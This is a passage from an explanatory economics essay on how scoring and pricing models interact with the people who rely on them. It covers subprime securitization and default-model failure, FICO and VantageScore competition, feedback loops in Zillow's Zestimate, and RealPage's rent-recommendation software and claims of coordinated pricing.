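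The original researchers replied that private investors and the two government-sponsored companies bought loans in separate markets, and that combining the two had hidden a jump in the share of loans sold to private investors. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) again found that securitization affected lenders' checks on subprime borrowers with low documentation. Bubb and Kaufman countered that 18% of the loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets could not have been separate. They also cited the reply's results for a single lender. At a credit score of 620, the share of loans it sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. It seems unlikely that such a small change in the chance of selling a loan nearly doubled the default rate.

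The guidelines explain the cutoff at 620 better than securitization does. Securitization may still have made lenders less careful in general, but researchers cannot use a cutoff that came from the guidelines to measure that effect.

Both sides accept that lenders checked borrowers less carefully once their score reached 620. Bubb and Kaufman also found evidence of this in the share of low-documentation loans, which jumped at both 620 and 660. The two sides disagree about whether the reduced checking did harm. In Keys and colleagues' account, investors were buying loans that lenders no longer had a reason to examine. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the guidelines may have improved lending by directing costly checks to the applicants most likely to default. Lenders still didn't collect private information about applicants above the cutoff, but some of it may not have been worth the cost.

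### A default model that stopped working

Comparing loans from different years avoids the dispute about 620. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, the share of these loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%, and lenders came to rely much more on recorded data when setting interest rates. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house together explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. In the 1990s, lenders had often charged different rates to borrowers with the same recorded data, but rates for people with the same score became more alike over the period, especially for scores below 600.

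Rajan and colleagues then built a default model similar to those of the rating agencies, the firms that grade securities for investors. It used the borrower's credit score and level of documentation, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate and other terms of the loan. They fitted it on loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later borrowers would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and its errors grew. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

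For example, suppose 100 applicants have the same low score and the same loan terms, and 20 of them would default. In 1998 the lender interviews all of them and turns away 12 of the 20. It makes 88 loans, and eight of them, or 9%, default. An analyst later fits a model to these loans. The analyst has no record of the interviews or the 12 rejected applicants, so the model predicts a 9% default rate for anyone with this score and these terms, even though the rate would have been 20% without the interviews. In 2005 the lender expects to sell its loans and skips the interviews. It lends to all 100 applicants, and 20 of them default. The model still predicts 9%, because the applicants' scores and loan terms are the same as in 1998.

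This is an example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship may break down when the people whose behaviour produced it change what they do. If the explanation is correct, the errors should be largest where interviews and other private information had mattered most. Consistent with this, Rajan and colleagues found larger errors for borrowers with low scores, for those borrowing a large share of the house's value and, from 2003 onwards, for loans with low documentation. When they instead fitted the model on the earliest loans and predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitization, its average errors were close to zero.

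Falling house prices are an obvious alternative explanation, and they were part of the problem. Rajan and colleagues tested this by refitting the model each year on all earlier loans and then also giving it the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster at the time could have known. The table gives the number of percentage points by which each version underestimated the default rate:

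| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 only | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model on newer data reduced its errors, but those data still came from loans made when lenders checked more. House prices accounted for about 40% of the remaining error in 2005 and 60% in 2006. They cannot explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because average US house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made.

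Interest rates among people with the same score converged, which is evidence against another explanation, that selling loans gave lenders cheaper funds and so made riskier borrowers worth accepting. Lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, and rates should have spread out. The evidence for lost private information is still indirect, since by definition the data do not contain that information. Much else also changed in the mortgage market over those ten years, but the pattern of errors is hard to explain otherwise.

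In the version of their paper published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues describe how lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics pointed to a worse borrower.

The three main rating agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, all estimated risk from recorded data such as credit scores. Their models therefore missed the same information, and investors who relied on them all underestimated defaults. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the losses had begun. An index based on the highest-rated subprime securities had started falling in July, and it lost about 45% in eight months.

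### A second score from the same files

For decades, lenders could use only the versions of the FICO score now called Classic FICO for loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In April 2026 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) that the two companies were introducing their first new scoring models in decades. The stated aim was to lower costs after years of rising prices for credit scores. At first, only 50 lenders could use one of the new models, VantageScore 4.0, but on September 4 the agency opened it to every lender that sells loans to the two companies.

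Lenders have adopted VantageScore quickly. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37% of the applications for conventional mortgages (those without government insurance) that lenders created in Desktop Underwriter in September included a VantageScore. By VantageScore's own count, its model accounted for 5% of mortgages securitized that month and more than 20% in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). The share of applications can be higher than the share of securitized mortgages because a lender can include the score without using it to set the price, and because loans take time to close and sell.

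The three credit bureaus created VantageScore together, and it uses the same files as FICO, so the two scores are not necessarily independent. If a bureau has wrongly recorded an unpaid debt, both scores will probably be too low. But the models use the files differently. VantageScore 4.0 takes account of how a person's debts have changed over time, and it can score someone with one month of credit history, while Classic FICO needs at least six. Someone with three months of history would previously have been turned down by every lender that required a FICO score, so a second model gives them another chance to qualify.

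*Cracking the tape* (2024), an analysis by the actuarial firm Milliman of 4.07 million loans made between 2011 and 2023, has the best available data on how far the scores disagree. The correlation between the two scores was 0.73. This is not the error correlation ρ from the first section, because two scores that both predict default well should often agree even if their errors are unrelated. The correlation is probably higher among all applicants, because the sample contains only loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought when lenders used Classic FICO, and so includes very few borrowers with low FICO scores.

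Milliman also found that borrowers with higher VantageScores defaulted less often than others in the same FICO range, and the same was true of higher FICO scores within a VantageScore range. Each score therefore contains some information that the other lacks. VantageScore claims that its model is the better predictor. Sichelman's *'Great Credit Score War' Heats Up* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, corrected two flaws in the company's comparison and found that this advantage largely disappeared, leaving only marginal differences. If the two scores are about equally good, a lender would learn most by combining them.

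The rules encourage lenders to choose between a borrower's FICO score and VantageScore. Until October, a lender had to subtract 20 points from a borrower's VantageScore before looking up the price of the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now use the same price table for both scores, and the lender decides which score to submit. United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The lender has good reason to submit the 708, but Milliman's results suggest that such a borrower is riskier than most people with that VantageScore, though safer than most with a FICO score of 642.

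As a rough calculation, suppose the two scores have the same average and each has a standard deviation of 50 points. With a correlation of 0.73 and normally distributed scores, the higher of a borrower's two scores is on average about 15 points above the average for either score alone. If every lender used the higher score, borrowers across the market would look about 15 points safer on average, even though they were the same borrowers.

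The shared price table may also treat different risks as equal. For scores above 740, Milliman found that default rates were about 41% higher in a given VantageScore range than in the same FICO range, or about 17% higher when it left out the pandemic. These figures come from a period when lenders had no reason to look for borrowers who looked better under VantageScore. Lenders now have a reason to do so, and default rates at a given VantageScore may rise above those on the old loans. The models of the 2000s failed for the same reason, because they relied on loans made before lenders changed how they selected borrowers.

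Melissa Cohn, a mortgage executive in New York, said her company would keep using FICO rather than VantageScore until forced to change, because FICO was "more conservative" (Once, 2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*). She had not seen any of her portfolio lenders, which keep the loans they make, wanting to use VantageScore. Lenders that bear their own losses might well be slower to adopt a score that tends to be higher. However, Cohn's account is one person's experience, and the new rules matter less to lenders that do not sell their loans.

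A separate proposal would require lenders to consult two credit bureaus instead of three. Analysts at Bank of America Securities calculated that this would raise borrowers' scores under either model (Finkelstein, 2026, *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*). Lenders could also miss a debt that appears only in the file of the bureau they left out.

Pennymac, one of the largest lenders, requires a report with both scores for every borrower when it buys loans that smaller lenders have priced on VantageScore. This is a partial safeguard, because a buyer can see how often lenders chose the higher score and whether those borrowers defaulted more than the price table assumed. Milliman was unsure whether future mortgage data would include both. A newer FICO model, FICO 10T, is due to be fully in use by September 2028, which will give lenders another score to choose from.

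## Zillow's home value estimates

Lenders eventually find out whether a credit score was too high, because the borrower either repays or defaults. A house's true value is never revealed in this way, so an estimate can only be checked against the sale price. The buyer and seller may both have read the estimate before they agreed on that price. If they relied on it, the price will be closer to the estimate, and the estimate will look more accurate than it is.

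The best-studied example is the Zestimate, which the US property website Zillow publishes free for more than 110 million homes. Zillow uses sale prices to calculate new Zestimates. This can create a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes behaviour and that behaviour becomes the model's new data. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* denies the first half of this loop, saying that the estimate does not influence a home's list price (the price the seller asks) and is meant to track the market, not drive it. Two research teams have tested this claim.

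### How Zillow makes the estimate

Zillow values homes much as an estate agent does, by looking at what similar homes nearby have sold for, but on a larger scale. Its neural network estimates values from tax records, past sales and facts such as a home's size and location. According to *Home Sweet AI Appraised Home*, the network replaced roughly 1,000 separate models, each for a different local market. Zillow updates most estimates several times a week, but they don't account for unreported renovations.

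Zillow keeps the details of how it calculates its home value estimates, called Zestimates, secret, but averaging the prices of a few comparable sales comes close to reproducing them. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, studied 1,346 houses in and around Pittsburgh. Zillow showed four or five comparable sales on each house's page, and their average price explained about 96% of the variation in Zestimates. When a new comparable sale raised that average by 2.3%, the Zestimate rose by about 1.9%, so an inflated sale price raises the estimates of similar homes.

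Once a home goes on the market, Zillow also uses the list price in its estimate. The Close's *Zillow Estimates Guide* gives a median error of 1.94% for listed homes and 7.06% for unlisted ones, measured against the eventual sale price. Among the example cities in Clever Real Estate's *Zillow Zestimate Accuracy*, the error for unlisted homes ranges from 4.62% in Colorado Springs to 9.10% in Cleveland.

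The figure for listed homes is of little use for judging the model's own ability, because the model's inputs include the list price. In Malik and Manzoor's data, 55% of homes sold within 1% of their list price, so in those cities the list price alone would have had a median error of 1% or less. The list price does add some of the seller's private information to the estimate. A seller who has put in a new kitchen will ask for more, which raises the Zestimate, but has no reason to ask for less if the basement floods.

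### How far sellers and buyers follow it

List prices and Zestimates would move together even if no seller looked at Zillow, because better houses get higher values in both. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019 to isolate the effect of Zestimates on list prices. Suppose an update adds more to the estimate for an extra bathroom. Zestimates jump for houses with many bathrooms, although the houses haven't changed. If their owners then ask for more than owners of similar houses did just before the update, the Zestimate is probably the reason. The method fails only if sellers happened to change how much they value bathrooms at the same time.

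Fu and colleagues collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample contains 38,491 homes that went on sale. For those listed in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. The effect was 0.579% for listings within about a month of an update, where the method is most reliable.

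Buyers see both the list price and a Zestimate that already reflects it. Among homes with the same list price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. This result is less secure because it rests on 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and without the June update the effect was 0.054% and no longer statistically significant. It leaves out Texas, which does not require sellers to disclose prices. Fu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how long it took to sell.

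Malik and Manzoor used algorithm updates in the same three cities and found a much weaker response from sellers. They compared homes whose Zestimate at listing was higher than the updated algorithm's value for the same date with homes whose Zestimate was lower. By this measure, the first group's Zestimates were on average 7.1% too high and the second group's 7.1% too low. List prices differed by only 1.4% between the two groups, and sale prices by 2.2%. Reliance, measured by sale prices, was therefore about 15%, meaning that a Zestimate $10,000 higher raises the expected sale price by $1,500. Reliance was about 50% for the cheapest homes, which tend to be more standardised, and 10% for expensive ones.

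Both studies contradict Zillow's claim that the Zestimate does not influence list prices, but one estimates that list prices move by about 73 cents for each dollar of change in the Zestimate, and the other estimates 10 cents. Neither study explains the difference. For comparison, the estate agents in the Tucson experiment moved their appraisals by about 49 cents for each dollar of change in the list price. How quickly errors disappear depends on the true size of the Zestimate's influence.

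### A 10% error, followed through one cycle

Suppose that every house in an area is worth $400,000 and that sellers would normally ask for $408,000. Zillow mistakenly values all of them at $440,000, which is 10% too high. In a simulation by Fu and colleagues, the error then passes through these steps:

1. Sellers add 73.3% of the $40,000 error to their list price, which becomes about $437,300.
2. Zillow sees list prices $29,300 above normal and adds 56.5% of that to the Zestimates of the listed homes, which reach about $456,600.
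3. Buyers add 8.1% of the Zestimate's error to what they would have paid, so the homes sell for about $404,600.
4. For homes not yet on the market, Zillow averages recent sale prices and list prices, after scaling the list prices down by the usual 2%. With equal numbers of each, the new Zestimate is about $416,700.

The error has fallen from 10% to 4.2%, and another two cycles would reduce it to 0.7%. It shrinks because sellers and buyers also rely on their own knowledge of the houses, so each adds only part of the error to what they would have asked or paid anyway.

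Two of these steps are questionable. In the second, the Zestimate rises even though the list price is below it, and a model that gave weight to the list price would more probably move the other way. The third step leaves out the effect of the list price on the sale price. In the data, a 1% higher list price went with a 0.939% higher sale price among homes with the same Zestimate. Part of that must reflect better houses having higher list prices, so it overstates how far asking for more leads buyers to pay more. Including it in full gives an upper limit on the error:

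| | Fu and colleagues' simulation | With the full link from list price to sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Error in first Zestimate | 10% | 10% |
| Error in list price | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Error in sale price | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Error in next Zestimate | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Error after three cycles | 0.7% | 4.3% |

The error fades in both cases, but it could take much longer than in the simulation. The 15% reliance that Malik and Manzoor measured suggests that it fades at the faster end of the range. They compared sale prices directly, so the 15% already includes any effect through the list price. At that level of reliance, a 10% error would raise sale prices by only about 1.5%.

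Fu and colleagues ran the simulation week by week with 10,000 homes. In week 21 they raised the Zestimates by 20% on average, with the amount varying from home to home. List and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. When they raised one week's sale prices by 20% instead, the effects disappeared in about 20 weeks. Zillow tends to hide a Zestimate that is far from the list price, and adding this rule to the simulation made prices recover sooner.

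An error in a single home's estimate matters even less, because only a small part of it passes to each comparable home. Malik and Manzoor found that a sale price $10,000 higher raises the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more each. If one home's Zestimate is $40,000 too high, 15% reliance makes its sale price $6,000 too high, which raises the 25 other estimates by about $1,200 each. The new errors total $30,000, less than the original $40,000, and very few of those 25 homes will sell before other sales correct their estimates.

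This dilution works best if errors are as likely to be too low as too high. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) objects that errors in both directions may still push prices the same way. For example, suppose half of all Zestimates are 10% too high and half are 10% too low, and sellers rely on the high estimates but ignore the low ones. With 15% reliance on the high estimates, the average sale price is 0.75% too high. Zillow's next estimates start from those prices, and repeating the process brings the average to about 0.8% above its true level, where it stays. With 50% reliance, it would settle at about 3.3% above.

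### The shock of March 2020

Fu and colleagues used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether real markets behave like the simulation. They took homes listed in the month before the US government declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 that had no buyer until afterwards. The sellers had set their list prices without knowing the shock was coming, so the ratio of sale price to list price shows how it affected demand in each zip code. They adjusted this ratio for the features of the homes and neighbourhoods and for the same ratio in 2019. They then compared zip codes where prices had been unexpectedly high with those where prices had been unexpectedly low.

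If the loop amplified errors, the gap between these two groups would have grown. The table shows how much higher the figures were in the first group, for homes listed later in the year:

| Homes listed in 2020 | Zestimate before listing | List price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | +5.6% | +1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | +4.8% | +4.3% | +4.7% |
| July–August | +4.5% | +4.9% | +2.7% |
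| September–October | +2.1% | +2.7% | +1.7% |
| November–December | +4.0% | +2.3% | −2.7% |

The gap in sale prices peaked in May and June, and none of the gaps was statistically significant after August. This is decent evidence that the errors don't keep growing, but weaker evidence that they vanished, because the margins of error are roughly 3 to 6 percentage points and the gap in Zestimates was still 4% at the end of the year. A local surge in demand would probably fade anyway. The Zestimate may have slowed this down, but there was no comparison group of neighbourhoods without Zestimates to test that.

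### When accuracy and reliance raise each other

Fu and colleagues' simulation keeps people's reliance on the Zestimate fixed. Malik and Manzoor instead ask what happens if people rely on it more when Zillow reports a smaller error. In their model, people weight the Zestimate and their own valuation by precision, as in the first section's example of the buyer and the website. If their own valuations have error variance σₑ² and Zillow reports an error variance of σ̂², their reliance is

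α = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σ̂²).

Zillow calculates its error by comparing Zestimates with sale prices. But when people rely on a Zestimate, the sale price moves a fraction α of the way towards it, so Zillow measures only 1−α of the gap between the Zestimate and the price the home would otherwise have sold for. The smaller reported error leads people to rely on the Zestimate more, which shrinks the reported error further.

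Malik and Manzoor give an example with $1 million homes, where people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000. Before publishing any estimates, Zillow measures its error as $20,000. The table follows this case and another in which the model is better, with a measured error of about $14,100:

| Round | Reliance (first error $20,000) | Error Zillow then measures | Reliance (first error $14,100) | Error Zillow then measures |
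|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $16,000 | 33% | $9,400 |
| 2 | 28% | $14,400 | 53% | $6,700 |
| 3 | 33% | $13,500 | 69% | $4,300 |
| 4 | 35% | $12,900 | 84% | $2,200 |
| In the end | 50% | $10,000 | 100% | $0 |

The model has hardly improved in either case. In the first, its true error is still about $18,700 when Zillow measures an error of $10,000. In the second, which has the more accurate model, the measured error falls to zero because every home sells for exactly its Zestimate. The next Zestimates are averages of those sales, so prices no longer reflect any of the private information that buyers and sellers have. If a new railway station made a neighbourhood more attractive, prices there would not respond. In this set-up, reliance reaches 100% whenever the error Zillow first measures is less than twice the error in people's own valuations.

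The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Malik and Manzoor agree that a mistake in one home's Zestimate gradually fades, because sellers have other information, and that such mistakes do not produce a market-wide bubble. The feedback loop they describe affects the model's measured accuracy, which looks better as more people follow the model. Fu and colleagues show that, at the level of reliance they found in 2019, errors fade. If reliance rose towards 100%, errors would fade ever more slowly and eventually not at all. The papers therefore disagree mainly about whether reliance rises.

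There is reason to doubt that this feedback loop has gone very far. Surveys done before online estimates existed found that owners typically misjudged the value of their own homes by between 5.3% and 16%. With a Zestimate error of about 7%, the formula would give reliance of between 36% and 84% from the start, but Malik and Manzoor measured 15%. They suggest that many people never look at the Zestimate or give it less weight than its accuracy warrants, which would make the loop much weaker. If only a fifth of people used it, for instance, average reliance could not rise above 20%. At 15% reliance, the loop makes the measured error 15% smaller than it would be if nobody saw the estimates, so a published error of 7.06% would have been about 8.3% without the loop.

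The published error rates have also stayed almost the same. Fu and colleagues recorded 1.9% for listed homes and 6.9% for unlisted ones in March 2022, slightly below the current figures. If the feedback loop were getting stronger, the error rates should have fallen, though changes in the housing market could have hidden the effect.

Malik and Manzoor think the ranges Zillow displayed around its Zestimates before June 2021 may have been too narrow, a sign of overconfidence. When Zillow introduced a major update that month, the average range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value, even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. This is only a hint, because Zillow may equally have changed how it calculates the range.

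Zillow could settle the question with an experiment in which it kept calculating Zestimates for some randomly chosen homes but hid them from the public until the homes sold. If reliance is 15%, its errors on those homes should be about 18% larger than on the others. It would also need to add small random errors to some displayed estimates and repeat this over several years, to see whether sale prices followed those estimates more closely as the reported error fell. Malik and Manzoor note that buyers might look up the neighbours' Zestimates when one was missing, and that publishing deliberately wrong home values would attract criticism. Zillow also earns much of its money from advertising to people who visit the site for its estimates, so it has little commercial reason to test whether they are less accurate than they appear.

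### Who gains from the estimate

An estimate can distort prices and still leave people better off than having no estimate. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a *Marketing Science* study by Runshan Fu and four colleagues, used data on 4,027 homes in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods to model how people buy and sell, then compared outcomes with and without the Zestimate. On average, the Zestimate raised sellers' profit by 4.36% and buyers' surplus (the value of a home to its buyer beyond the price paid) by 5.94% (INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025)).

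The gains come mainly from patience. A seller who is unsure what a house is worth may accept an early offer that is too low. One who is more certain can wait for a buyer who really wants that house, and this benefits the buyer as well. The Zestimate is less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, but people there have less to go on without it, and they gained more:

| | Poorer neighbourhoods | Richer neighbourhoods |
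|---|---|---|
| Increase in sellers' profit | 4.78% | 4.21% |
| Increase in buyers' surplus | 9.09% | 7.26% |

Even wrong estimates often helped buyers or sellers. Buyers' surplus rose for 73% of the homes that Zillow had overvalued, but sellers' profit rose for only 44% of those it had undervalued. Param Vir Singh, one of the researchers, said total gains could be another 31% higher if the estimates were as accurate for poorer neighbourhoods as for richer ones.

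These figures depend on the model, since nobody has observed Pittsburgh without the Zestimate. The model assumes the Zestimate is right on average, which rules out a constant bias. It also leaves out bidding wars and assumes that buyers consider one home at a time, as Miller explains in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*. Malik and Manzoor's model likewise includes a benefit from reduced uncertainty. In it, sellers who do not mind risk gain on average no matter how much people rely on the Zestimate, but cautious sellers can lose because errors in the Zestimate raise or lower sale prices by chance.

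Sellers are likely to ask too much when Zillow overvalues their home. Fu, Jin and Liu estimate that a Zestimate $40,000 too high adds about $29,000 to the list price, while Malik and Manzoor estimate about $4,000. It is uncertain how much this hurts sellers, because buyers see the same inflated Zestimate and may not be put off by the high price. In Malik and Manzoor's data, overvalued homes sold about four days sooner than undervalued ones with a similar markup, though this difference was only weakly significant. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* cites studies which found that sellers who listed below the Zestimate tended to earn less, even if they sold faster. This gives sellers a reason to treat the Zestimate as a minimum, which is consistent with the same studies' finding that most list prices that differ from the Zestimate are higher.

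### When Zillow bought the houses itself

From 2018 Zillow also bought homes directly from owners, then repaired and resold them, through a business called Zillow Offers. It planned to use its new neural network there too, and in 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some homes. That November it announced that it was closing the business. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

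Zillow said the main reason was the difficulty of forecasting prices. The Zestimate estimates what a home would sell for today, but Zillow had the harder task of predicting what it would sell for several months later, after repairs. A shortage of workers and materials had slowed those repairs, so Zillow held homes for longer and had to forecast further ahead. The forecasts were central to the failure, but the size of the loss also depended on how many homes Zillow chose to buy using them, and it had been buying at a record pace.

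Malik and Manzoor had argued that a company that trades hundreds of homes is well placed to profit from algorithmic prices because its random gains and losses average out. But overestimating price growth by two percentage points costs the company $8,000 on every $400,000 house, and these losses do not average out.

Zillow can also lose money because owners know more about their homes than it does, and this loss does not average out. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 homes, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Because of what the owners know, 15 of those with high offers accept, but only five of those with low offers do. Zillow has valued the 100 homes correctly on average, but it overpays by an average of $10,000 on the 20 it buys. Owners whose homes have problems Zillow may not know about, such as a flooded basement, are especially likely to accept. How much of Zillow's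 loss arose in this way is unknown.

There is no evidence that the Zestimate's feedback loop caused the losses. Companies that buy homes in this way made only about 1% of US home purchases in 2019, too few to have much effect on prices nationally. Zillow discovered its mistake within months because it had to resell the homes at prices that buyers would pay. But when an owner sells too cheaply because of a low Zestimate, Zillow loses nothing, and the low price becomes part of the data for the next estimate.

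## RealPage's rent-pricing software

Zillow's estimates miss much of what buyers and sellers know about a house. By contrast, RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, recommends rents using information from competing landlords, such as the rents in their signed leases and the flats they expect to fall vacant, so its recommendations may be better informed than a landlord's own guess. Tenants can still end up paying more, because landlords who would otherwise compete for them get rent recommendations from the same software.

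RealPage has sold three pricing programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), share much of their code. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), was YieldStar's main competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) found that after the purchase, RealPage supplied more than 95% of the apartment buildings that used pricing software.

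RealPage prefers to describe its reach as a share of all US rental homes. According to Multifamily Dive, the company says that less than 7% of them use AIRM or YieldStar and less than 4% use LRO. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that about 4.2 million flats use such software, or more than 30% of flats in buildings with at least 20 units. These figures are compatible because most rentals are houses or flats in small buildings, whose owners rarely buy the software. Use also varies by place. In 2019, 3% of the Milwaukee buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data used pricing software, compared with 92% of those in Irvine, California.

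Most landlords are small relative to their markets. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In Seattle, the score for ownership of apartment buildings was 61. Counting all of RealPage's customers as one landlord raises it to about 2,800. US regulators call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

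### How the software sets a rent

Much of the public information about the programs comes from the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an antitrust complaint that quotes the company's internal documents and employees. The complaint gives only the plaintiffs' side, and RealPage settled before the allegations could be tested at trial.

Every night, AIRM and YieldStar calculate a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar flats in one building. They compare the number of leases signed with a forecast and recommend a change if the two don't match. They set the size of the change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent. After the landlord chooses a rent for the floor plan, the software adjusts it for each flat based on factors such as the view, how long the flat has been empty and when the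 new lease would end.

The complaint alleges that the software uses competitors' nonpublic data at almost every step. It looks up what tenants in similar buildings nearby pay after discounts. If those rents rise, it recommends an increase even when the landlord's own building is on target. It also uses competitors' leases to estimate how tenants respond to rents, and competitors' expected vacancies to avoid having too many leases end at once. RealPage had access to data on more than 16 million flats, including many whose landlords did not use its pricing programs, and called landlords more than 50,000 times a month to collect more. LRO users instead typed in competitors' rents each week, which they took from public websites or sometimes got by asking the competitors.

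In a document that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, RealPage says a building's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents". According to the company, the software uses aggregated, anonymous data from other landlords to work out how sensitive tenants are to price.

The Justice Department also describes several features that favour high rents. AIRM and YieldStar never recommend less than roughly the lowest rent at similar buildings, but they can recommend more than the highest rent there. When the software predicts that a building cannot fill its target number of flats, it lowers the target and looks for the rent that earns the most from fewer tenants. Another feature replaces some recommended decreases with the recent average rent but leaves increases unchanged. In 2023 a landlord with too many empty flats complained that AIRM was recommending increases while competitors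 were cutting their rents. A RealPage executive replied that the software recommended the highest rent it could "without affecting demand".

According to Courthouse News, RealPage says it also recommends lower rents and never advises landlords to keep empty flats off the market. That may be true, but a flat on the market can still stay empty if the rent is too high.

### How closely landlords follow it

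Each morning, a property manager can accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. According to the complaint, the manager can accept many recommendations at once but has to reject them one by one and give a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser reviews these reasons and takes disagreements to the manager's superior. Landlords can also set the software to accept recommendations automatically within limits. RealPage's default limits are a change of 3% a day and 8% a week.

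RealPage says landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. It counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. According to the complaint, nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that puts the acceptance rate at 80–90%.

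None of these figures measures how much landlords rely on the software. Suppose a flat's rent was $2,000 yesterday and the software recommends $2,040. If the manager ignores this and keeps the rent at $2,000, it is still within 2% of the recommendation. If the manager instead raises it to $2,015, more than a third of the way, RealPage would count this as a rejection because the rent is 1.2% below the recommendation. To measure reliance, a researcher would also need the previous rents, or an experiment that changed some recommendations at random.

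### Faster pricing or joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim studied how rents changed when landlords adopted the software, using yearly data on rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They searched press releases, archived industry surveys and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they started.

The software could affect rents in two ways. It could help landlords react faster when demand changes, or it could recommend the rents that are most profitable for its users as a group. These would leave different traces in the data:

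| | Faster pricing, in a recession | Faster pricing, in a recovery | Joint pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents, compared with non-users | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Users' occupancy, compared with non-users | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents, as more buildings adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy, as more buildings adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

There is good evidence that landlords using the software adjusted rents faster as the market changed. In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, their buildings charged about 3.7% less than similar buildings in the same city that never adopted it. By 2015 they charged 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The evidence on occupancy during the recession is weaker. Occupancy in users' buildings was 0.4 percentage points higher in 2009, but the difference was not statistically significant, and an alternative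 method found a similarly uncertain fall.

The higher rents in the recovery could come from either faster or joint pricing, so Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Their estimates imply that if the share of a neighbourhood's flats using YieldStar rises from 20% to 60%, YieldStar users' rents rise by about 1.6% and their occupancy falls by 1.6 points. For LRO, the figures are 2.9% and 2.2 points. The spread of one program had no significant effect on users of the other. With larger neighbourhoods, two of the effects of one program's spread on the occupancy of the other's users were significant, but they had opposite signs.

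Faster pricing alone cannot explain why rents rose while occupancy fell. In a recovery, landlords who are slow to raise rents charge too little and draw tenants from other landlords. As more of them adopt the software, existing users should be able to charge more and fill more flats. Strong local demand would also raise both rents and occupancy. But if property taxes or repair bills happened to rise most where the software was spreading, landlords would charge more and lose tenants without any coordination.

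### The test for coordination

To rule out costs as the explanation, Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether rents better matched what landlords would charge to maximise their own profits or their joint profits. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month, and each let flat costs $1,000 a month to run. Raising the rent by $50 drives away ten tenants, so the landlord's profit falls from $50,000 to 90 × $550 = $49,500. But if two of those tenants move into empty flats in a competitor's building at $1,500, with the same running costs, the competitor gains 2 × $500 = $1,000. Together the landlords are $500 better off, so software that maximised their joint profit would recommend the increase.

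These numbers are close to the paper's estimates for ten large cities. A building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3% of its tenants, and about a fifth of those who leave move to another building in the data. If all the buildings raise their rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3% of their tenants.

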